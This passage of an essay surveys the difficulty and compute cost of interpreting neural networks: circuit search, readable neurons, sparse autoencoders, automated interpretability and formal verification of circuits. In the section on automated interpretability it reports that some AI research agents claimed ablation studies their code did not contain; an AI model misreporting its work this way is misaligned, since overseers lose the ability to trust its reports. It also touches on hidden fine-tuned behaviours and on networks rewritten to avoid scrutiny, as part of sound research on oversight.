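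Other methods have failed in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects published cases in which maps of important pixels, circuit searches and sparse autoencoders gave plausible results on random networks. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a longer list of features, few of them active at once.) The paper's basic remedy is to repeat each analysis on copies of the network with random weights, which requires no new training. Twenty copies are enough for a 5% test, because if the trained network were no different from the copies, it would score higher than all 20 only one time in 21.

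Circuits found in trained networks are also unstable. The paper cites studies in which the circuit changed with minor experimental choices or failed on new inputs. In toy networks small enough to search exhaustively, researchers found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, and many remained even when circuits had to be both faithful and minimal.

Even a very small network can have more than one faithful, minimal circuit. Suppose two neurons each copy the same input, and the network outputs 1 if their sum is at least 0.5. When the input is 1, deleting either neuron changes nothing, so a researcher who deletes neurons one at a time and restores each before testing the next will conclude that neither matters. A greedy search deletes whichever neuron it tests first and keeps the other, so two researchers who test the neurons in different orders will find different circuits.

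Results like these are good evidence that published explanations can be wrong or arbitrary, but poor evidence that interpretation takes a lot of computation. When a network contains many faithful circuits, a search is more likely to find one. In the paper's terms, the behaviour is overdetermined, meaning that several mechanisms are each enough to produce it, and finding an explanation can become "too easy". Researchers still lack a reason to prefer one circuit over another. Running the same test for longer won't provide that reason, but a different intervention might, such as copying in a neuron's value from another input.

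Redundancy does increase the computation needed to be sure of disabling a behaviour. If three neurons in a network of 1,000 are interchangeable, deleting any one or two neurons leaves the behaviour intact, and there are about 166 million sets of three to try. With four interchangeable neurons, there are 41 billion sets. But if the interchangeable neurons are active on the same inputs, a program can group neurons by their activity and find the set almost immediately.

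It is also possible that no small circuit exists. Adolfi and colleagues call it a hypothesis that networks carry out their tasks through small circuits. A heuristic that returns a large circuit may have missed a small one, or it may have found roughly the best circuit available. The experiments on unstable circuits do not distinguish between these cases.

### Neurons with one main job

For years, the strongest evidence that trained networks are tangled was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, researchers would have to separate these concepts before they could study the network, and they developed sparse autoencoders to do this.

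In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the early examples of superposition. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

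Part of the change comes from better tools and a different idea of what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs until someone noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it only analysed earlier text. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job that expanded to include a related phrase, though a stricter judge might call it two. The essay acknowledges how much the percentages depend on such choices.

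The essay's experiment on images depends less on definitions. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had adopted these improvements to help deep layers learn. This gives a possible reason why networks that train well would also be easier to interpret, which the argument based on training's success lacked. The evidence comes from only one family of image models, though.

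*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, examined another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small perceptrons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, a second model distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable performance.

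The 95% may be less impressive than it sounds. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the second model wrongly flags 5% of the others, the model would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. The 73% is more informative because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the network gets from the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

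Two researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output the word "John", but the automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't include the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

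There may be a theoretical reason for this. Linsefors (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but not in the perceptron neurons, partly because compressing everything everywhere would create too much interference. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, neurons explain the network worse than principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. That conflicts with a general claim about neurons, but fits Cammarata's view that older architectures were harder to read.

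### Readable neurons in a hard network

Finding a network's smallest circuit could be hard even if every neuron represented exactly one thing, as the clique network proves. Each of its inner neurons clearly stands for one person or one pair of acquaintances, yet finding its smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard. The neurons in the 17-node network are just as easy to label. The hardness comes from how the neurons combine, which surveys of individual neurons don't measure.

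So the new findings mostly count against a different worry, that researchers would have no meaningful parts to work with. They also help the search indirectly, because a researcher looking for the circuit that closes quotation marks can start with neurons whose descriptions mention quotation marks. Strong activations are a trace that takes little computation to detect, like the one that made the large clique easy to find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that perceptron neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and presents an automated method for tracing circuits on neurons directly.

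How sparse depends on how one counts. The post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in all four families of dense models:

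| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of active neurons kept also leaves out the model's always-on expert, which the test left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share rose to about 18%.

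No one could read a circuit of 286,000 neurons, however clear each label is. This set is also not the smallest circuit for the prediction. The test ranks neurons by how strongly they activate, and a neuron can activate strongly without affecting the next word. The numbers therefore reflect one simple rule for choosing neurons, and a better search might find far smaller sets.

Factual recall is also easier to understand in its parts than as a whole. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. They call such facts distributed but readable. Reading the neurons can show what the model is drawing on, but predicting whether it will answer correctly requires working out how the neurons' many partial contributions add up. ARC's researchers had the same problem when they tried to deduce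 the accuracy of their 432-parameter network.

In practice, readable neurons have been useful without replacing other tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to a model.

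All of these descriptions are based on text that researchers already had. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, notes that an original aim of the field was to predict behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. A description that fits a neuron on billions of ordinary tokens may not hold on other kinds of text. Goodfire's agents did write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which shows that some descriptions extend beyond familiar text but not what else might activate the same neurons.

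### How to measure the difficulty

The theorems are about the time it takes to find the smallest circuit, so the most direct test is to time that search in trained networks. Researchers could train networks with 50, 100, 200 and 400 neurons on the same task and run an exact solver on each. If the search time grows polynomially, each doubling of the network multiplies it by roughly the same factor, which is eight for a cubic algorithm. If it grows exponentially, each doubling roughly squares the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

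The same experiment should include networks with random weights and networks compiled from logic puzzles, of the same sizes as the trained ones. If the solver slowed down on the puzzle networks but not on the trained networks, that would be good evidence that training avoids the worst case. If it slowed down on both, the theorems would be a fair guide to practice, at least for that task.

Researchers should also compare the exact answers with the circuits a greedy search finds. If the greedy circuits stay within 10% of the smallest size as networks grow, the hardness of the exact problem would hardly matter. Where the solver can't finish, researchers could compare the greedy circuits with the lower bound from Hadad and colleagues' blocking sets. Hadad and colleagues have made that comparison on small image-recognition networks, but the relevant measure here is how the gap changes as networks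 grow.

inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure. It could settle how many neurons have one main job, but the clique network would get a perfect score on that test, so the dispute over circuits needs the timing experiment as well.

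## How the cost of interpretation grows with the size of the model

The timing experiment would measure one idealised search, but AI companies have been interpreting real models with methods that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Some have published what they spent. In practical terms, interpretation is harder than training if it uses more computing or labour.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

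Much of the computing has gone into sparse autoencoders, the second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder works in two steps:

- feature i takes the value fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where wᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the activations;
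- the reconstruction of x is a constant plus the sum of fᵢdᵢ over all features, where dᵢ is a list of numbers as long as x.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activity. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token, and the active ones often correspond to something a person can recognise. One of Sonnet's features responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

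Templeton and colleagues studied one layer, halfway through the model, using lists of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### Why a complete list costs so much

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and an autoencoder with more features generally needs more steps. Finding rare concepts takes a very large number of features. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports Anthropic's rule of thumb that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens takes about a billion features, which is 30 times as many as in the largest autoencoder trained on Sonnet. Training an autoencoder of that size would take 30 times as much compute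 if the number of steps stayed the same, and 900 times as much if it grew in proportion to the number of features.

Longer lists also contained a larger share of features that Templeton and colleagues called dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the shortest list were dead, compared with 65% in the longest, so 32 times as many features gave only about 11 times as many live ones. (Some of the "dead" features may just have been rare, since a one-in-a-billion concept would probably not appear in 10 million tokens.) The longest list also did not include everything in the shortest. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* found related features in the longest list for only 7 of 22 safety-relevant features from the shortest.

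GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers that each pass on 12,288 numbers. Every feature needs two weights for each of those numbers, so 34 million features for one layer take about 825 billion weights, nearly five times as many as GPT-3 has. Lists of features for all 96 layers take about 450 times as many weights as GPT-3 has. Training them on only 1% as much text as GPT-3 was trained on would therefore use about 4.5 times its training compute, or 136 times with a billion features per layer. Skipping the arithmetic for inactive features could cut both figures by up to a factor of six. But 1% of GPT-3's training text is 3 billion tokens, in which a one-in-a-billion concept would appear about three times, so a serious attempt would need much more text.

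A transformer of width d has about 12d² weights per layer, and an autoencoder with F features has 2dF. With one autoencoder per layer, the autoencoders are F/(6d) times the size of the model. If they train on a fixed share of the model's text, their share of the compute rises when F grows faster than d. ARC conjectures that explaining a network takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to train it. Whether this is true of autoencoders would depend on how many features large models have, which nobody knows.

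Templeton and colleagues thought their lists of features were quite likely orders of magnitude too short. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

OpenAI's researchers measured how quickly extra compute helps. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), first released in 2024, they trained autoencoders on one layer of GPT-4 and fitted this curve to the results:

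error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

The error is the share of the variance that the reconstruction misses, and C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At C = 1/100,000, near the top of the plotted range, the error is about 24%. If the curve held for another five orders of magnitude, using as much compute on this one layer as on pretraining GPT-4 would still leave an error of 15%. The curve never falls below 9%, and halving the part of the error above 9% takes about 3,800 times as much compute. A lower reconstruction error does not necessarily make the list easier to read.

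### Shorter lists and cheaper tools

A partial list takes much less compute. Google DeepMind (2024) built Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, with about 15% of the compute it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters. It also had to store about 20 pebibytes of activations.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Endigest, an automated news summary, gives the totals as about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. The lists for each layer have about 16,000 or 256,000 features in every model, with up to a million on four selected layers. By the F/(6d) formula, a list of fixed length takes less computation relative to the model as the model gets wider. But if larger models represent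 more concepts, the list leaves out more of them.

Following a computation through the layers requires another tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's perceptrons using readable features. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one, so the number of connections between layers grows quickly. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with 26 layers, has 351 of these connections, while the 27-billion-parameter version, with 62 layers, has 1,953. McDougall and colleagues made the arithmetic grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square, mostly by skipping inactive features. But the number of weights still grows with the square, and they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

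Google DeepMind's interpretability team has changed its goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team had given fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, argued in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful alongside other methods. Anthropic's team made a similar change. It now puts more effort into safety problems it can help with within 18 months than into decomposing whole models, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

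The Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's newer tools, uses a single table of numbers to read out the concepts at a layer. Researchers calculate the table by averaging how small changes in that layer's activations affect what comes later. For a model as wide as GPT-3, the table has about 151 million entries, while a list of 34 million features has roughly 5,500 times as many weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that discards noisy parts of the average and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens quickly shows researchers some of what a model represents, but it does not list everything the model could represent.

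### The price of one circuit

Once researchers have components to work with, whether neurons or features, they still have to find the connections between them. The direct method is to patch in a value from another prompt and see what changes, which takes a separate run for every connection. A faster method, EAP-ig, uses slopes like those in gradient descent to estimate all the effects together. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, calculate that after an initial run to record activations, it takes about this many operations:

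12MSnd²(2 + f) + 12MSn²d + MLd

M is the number of prompts, n is the number of tokens in each, S is the number of transformer blocks, and d is the model's width. The perceptrons are f times as wide as the model, and L is the number of places where researchers record activations.

Yin and colleagues propose a regression method, CircuitLasso, that needs only the initial run. It predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, and the connections that remain form the circuit. After the initial run, this takes about

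ML(L − 1)d² / (2√ε)

operations, where ε is how close the fit must come to the best possible one.

For GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks, a width of 768 and perceptrons four times as wide, EAP-ig takes about 88 trillion operations and the regression about 33 trillion. These estimates assume that researchers record activations at 12 places on the 8,551 sentences that Yin and colleagues used, that each sentence has 20 tokens, and that √ε is 0.01. If the fit had to be precise enough for √ε to be 0.001, the regression would take 330 trillion operations, more than EAP-ig.

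Either way, the search takes far less compute than training. Including the initial run, EAP-ig does about as much work as training the model on 228,000 tokens. GPT-2's training text was about 40 gigabytes, or on the order of 10 billion tokens, so finding one circuit takes roughly 0.002% of the compute of one pass through it. That share doesn't rise with model size, and for the same prompts it falls as developers train on more text.

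Using features instead of neurons takes much more compute. The autoencoders for GPT-2 small have 32,768 features per layer, and the regression takes MD²/√ε operations to connect two layers with D features each. For the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers, that is about 10¹⁶ operations, or 0.2% of the compute used for training. Testing each of the roughly 12 billion possible connections separately would take eight times as much compute as training, even on a single 20-token sentence.

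| Task | Model | Compute as a share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders on one layer (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*) | GPT-4 | up to about 0.001% |
| Autoencoders with limited lists (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2 9B | about 15% |
| Every feature in every layer (estimate by Templeton and colleagues) | Claude 3 Sonnet | much more than 100% |
| One circuit of neurons, EAP-ig (calculated above) | GPT-2 small | about 0.002% |
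| One circuit of features, regression (calculated above) | GPT-2 small | about 0.2% |
| Every feature connection on one sentence, tested separately (calculated above) | GPT-2 small | about 800% |

The regression also soon requires a lot of compute as the lists get longer, because of the D² in the formula. With 34 million features instead of 32,768, each pair of layers takes about a million times as many operations. For a model like GPT-3, connecting all the neighbouring layers for a single behaviour would take about 30% of the training compute. A program that took advantage of how few features are active could use much less.

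Measured running times grow more slowly than these formulas might suggest. Yin and colleagues searched for the features that models use to predict someone's profession from a short biography. An intervention-based method took 258 seconds on a model with 70 million parameters and 908 seconds on one with 9 billion, while the regression took 37 and 107 seconds. The larger model has about 130 times as many parameters, but the search took only about three to four times as long. But the regression was run on only one layer in this test, and the times don't include reading the selected features.

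These methods also make errors. Yin and colleagues tested them on 16 small networks with known circuits, which average 3.3 connections each. The regression missed an average of 1.9 of these and EAP-ig missed 1.65, so neither found more than about half. The regression can also connect features that are correlated but don't influence each other. In GPT-2, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences.

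### Hours of reading

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, are circuits for individual prompts. Researchers replace a model's perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder, run a prompt, and hold the attention layers fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple multiplication, so a program can draw a graph showing which features contributed to the output and by how much. A person then has to work out what the graph means, group similar features, and test the explanation by changing features in the original model.

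When Anthropic announced the method, it said that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to IntuitionLabs. If each attempt takes three hours, each success takes about 12. One person would then need about a year and a half of full-time work to try to explain a thousand outputs, and about 750 would remain unexplained. In 2025, labour was therefore a tighter limit than compute for anyone using this method.

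### Whether the work outgrows the models

Interpretation may fall further behind as models improve. Larger models probably represent more concepts, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of parts. In inneratom-ai's measurements of the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose by a factor of 20.5 as the models became 100 times larger. The number of pairs of those neurons rose by a factor of about 420, so if most pairs could interact, the number of interactions would grow faster than the model.

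However, most possible connections don't matter on any one token. If 300 features are active at each of two layers, there are at most 90,000 connections between them, compared with about 10¹⁵ between two full sets of 34 million features. Explaining single outputs could therefore remain feasible even if mapping everything a model might do takes more compute than training it. The hardness theorems show the same gap between local and global claims.

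Speed is another concern, because a newly pretrained model generally needs new autoencoders. (Adapting a model for chat is less disruptive. McDougall and colleagues made autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by fine-tuning the ones for the base models.) In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) measured how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen text from the company's own code. They used log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity itself fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

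This may be a temporary surge. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, progress should slow when the backlog runs out. But capabilities had also accelerated by other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of this on three of four metrics by April 2026, and attributes it to reasoning models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses whether labs should use loss to hold capabilities back until understanding catches up, and points out that pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

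None of these measures shows how much there is to interpret. A fall in loss could come from thousands of new features or from better use of existing ones. The argument that interpretation scales worse than capability therefore has good evidence that capability is improving quickly, but little evidence of how much interpretation work each advance adds.

Interpretation can also become more necessary as models become more capable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, researchers have to rely more on tools that examine its internals, and tracing a model's activations takes far more compute and labour than reading what it writes.

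Researchers also have little existing understanding to build on. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in October 2026 that they understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). There is no standard way to calculate such a percentage, but even if Hilton's figure is too low by a factor of 100, 99% would remain to be explained. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts the whole approach because more than a decade of research has produced little of practical use.

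### Whether AI agents can do the labour

That record comes mostly from years when people interpreted features by hand. At ten minutes per feature, one person would need about 2,800 working years to describe 34 million features. If an AI model could describe each feature for a cent, describing all of them would cost about $340,000.

AI models already do much of this work. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages matched proposed descriptions of features. By 2026, Goodfire's agents were writing descriptions of neurons that predicted the neurons' activations fairly well. But the automatic rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested for individual weights mostly failed, even in sparse transformers.

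The labour could keep pace with new models if weaker models can interpret stronger ones, as tsogt argued in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* in November 2026. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. The hypothesis is most plausible for concepts both models have. If the stronger model has learned something the weaker one lacks, the weaker one may describe it as the nearest concept it knows, and the mistake would be hard to notice.

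Automation works best when a program can check the results. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that this makes progress in automated interpretability likely, but perhaps only for safety problems with well-specified objectives. Predicting when a neuron will be active is a well-specified task, and a program can score millions of attempts. An explanation of why a model deceived a user is harder to score.

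Agents that carry out whole research projects need more checking. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes MechEvalAgent, which tests whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. Some agents reported ablation studies that their code did not contain. The speaker argues that automating research will not advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation. The speaker adds that researchers do not yet have tools to evaluate the automated evaluators.

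These checks take compute too. If 5% of 34 million descriptions are wrong, there are 1.7 million errors, and nobody knows in advance where they are. Comparing a trained network with 20 randomly weighted copies, the precaution from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, means running each analysis 21 times. For a circuit that takes 0.002% of the training compute, the total is still only 0.042%, but for a set of autoencoders that takes 15%, it would be about three times the training compute.

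People may also have to do some of the checking. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, gives the example of a family doctor who uses a model's prediction about a patient. In this example, an explanation works if the doctor can use it to notice when the model has made a mistake. An AI agent can write such explanations quickly, but testing them requires doctors, cases with known errors, and time for the doctors to read the explanations.

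## Whether an explanation is cheaper to check than to find

A Sudoku solution is quick to check, so nobody needs to trust whoever solved it. If explanations of neural networks were as quick to check, they could come from any source, including an untrusted AI agent. Checking a circuit is that easy on one input, but checking it on every input is coNP-hard. Claims about a limited region of inputs fall between these extremes, and researchers have measured how much computation it takes to check some of them.

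### Certifying a circuit over a region

A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether any input in a region makes a network break a stated property. Verifiers normally analyse one network, but checking whether a circuit matches its network requires comparing two. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the two into one network. They copy the original, hold everything in the copy outside the circuit at a constant such as zero, and feed both versions the same input. The combined network outputs both results, and the verifier tries to prove that they never differ by more than a set tolerance for inputs in the region.

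In the two-neuron network from the first section, the total before the final threshold is h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5. If the circuit is h₁ alone, its total differs from the network's by 2h₂. When x₁ is between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.1, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.1, so h₂ is at most 0.1 and the totals differ by at most 0.2. This short calculation covers all of the infinitely many inputs in that region.

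A cruder calculation that bounds each neuron separately puts the network's total between 0.2 and 0.6 and the circuit's between 0.4 and 0.6, which shows only that they differ by at most 0.4. The extra 0.2 appears because this method lets h₁ have different values in the two totals. The verifier that Hadad and colleagues used, α,β-CROWN, gives tighter bounds because it writes them as linear functions of the inputs, so shared terms can cancel. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron is on and one where it is off, and bounds each case separately. Each extra neuron it splits can double the number of cases.

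### What certification costs

Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search twice, deleting one component at a time. In the sampling version, a deletion only had to keep the circuit's output close to the network's on three images. In the certified version, the verifier had to prove that the outputs stayed close for every image within a small per-pixel change of any of the three.

| Images | Components in the network | Sampling: time | Sampling: circuit size | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Certified: time | Certified: circuit size |
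|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway views) | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

All of the certified circuits necessarily held across the region, because the method deletes a component only if the verifier can certify what remains. More surprisingly, most of the sampled circuits failed on images almost identical to images where they had passed.

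The certified search makes one check per component, so on CIFAR-10 each check took about 41 seconds on average. That is far longer than the 0.23 seconds needed to find a plausible circuit by sampling, but only 1/72 of the time needed to find a certified one. Someone who received a correct circuit from an untrusted source could therefore verify it with one check instead of repeating the search. They could see its size immediately, but confirming that no single component could be removed would take about 19 more checks, one for each component in the circuit.

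The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of three images, and widening those neighbourhoods makes the circuits larger and therefore less useful. When Hadad and colleagues allowed the pixels of the MNIST images to change five times as much, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling the allowed change left 7.9 of 8 components in the circuit.

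They also certified circuits with the deleted components set to any values they could take on inputs in the region, instead of to zero. This took 5,409 seconds on CIFAR-10, and the circuits kept about 66 of the 72 components.

### What verifiers can handle

These networks are tiny. The one for MNIST has 10,479 parameters, yet the verifier sometimes failed to reach an answer within its limit of 45 seconds per query.

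Verification programs compete every year on a shared set of problems, most of which involve checking whether a network's output stays within limits across a region of inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. But almost a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers with roughly 4,000 parameters, and the people who propose problems choose ones they expect the programs to be able to solve.

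The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its size overstates what verifiers can do, because some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change. Most neurons then stay on or stay off for every allowed input, so the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases. The competition's vision transformers are a better guide to language models. Their designers limited them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. GPT-3 has more than two million times as many parameters.

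The best verifier, α,β-CROWN, can run out of time even on networks trained to be provably robust. One of the competition's organisers ran it on 60,000 problems about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 5% of the problems overall and on 14% of those for the worst network.

The same function can also be easier or harder to check depending on how the network computing it is written. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that can be either on or off within the region. The competition uses it to make old problems harder, and a developer could rewrite a network the same way to avoid scrutiny.

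Verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once. A user can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but currently has nothing to check when a tool answers that no counterexample exists. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof of that answer that a separate program can check.

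### Proofs that use an explanation

General-purpose verifiers mostly start from a network's architecture and weights, without any account of what it has learned. Such an account can make a proof much shorter. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of a logical circuit with eight inputs that always outputs true. Brute force confirms this by trying all 256 combinations of inputs. But the lower half of the circuit is a copy of the upper half with every "and" swapped for "or" and the "nots" rearranged so that it computes the opposite. The last gate joins the halves with "or", so the output is "A or not A". Confirming this pattern takes 23 comparisons. For a circuit of the same design with 64 inputs, it would take 191, while brute force would have to try about 18 billion billion combinations.

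Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starts, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has a single attention layer and no perceptrons. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

They worked out that the attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so a number that is ten higher gets roughly 230,000 times as much weight. They then turned parts of this explanation into proofs that the accuracy is at least some value:

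- Brute force uses no explanation and runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences.
- A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the network is right on (5, 60, 12, 30), it is enough to show that it is right on sequences made only of 60, 30 and 5, and on those made only of 60, 30 and 12. The proof therefore considers the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 262,144 combinations to examine in a few arrangements.
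- The shortest proofs also use the fact that small numbers get little weight. They treat all numbers far enough below the largest as if each did as much harm as the worst of them, so they only have to consider numbers in pairs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Largest, last and one other number | about 34 million | 95.3% |
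| Pairs of numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, with cruder bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The explanation makes the proof about four million times shorter while losing less than five percentage points, but making the proof another 16 times shorter loses 25 more. The last two rows differ in how they handle a quantity that appears in two terms. The cruder version bounds the terms separately, the same mistake that doubled the bound in the two-neuron example.

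This method suits explanations from untrusted sources. Gross and colleagues prove that each of their calculations gives a valid lower limit on accuracy for any network of this type, whether or not the network works as the explanation describes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a verifier program receives the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A false explanation can make the guarantee useless, such as "at least 0% accurate", but cannot make it false. The guarantee also helps grade the explanation, because among proofs of the same length, those for networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to guarantee higher accuracy.

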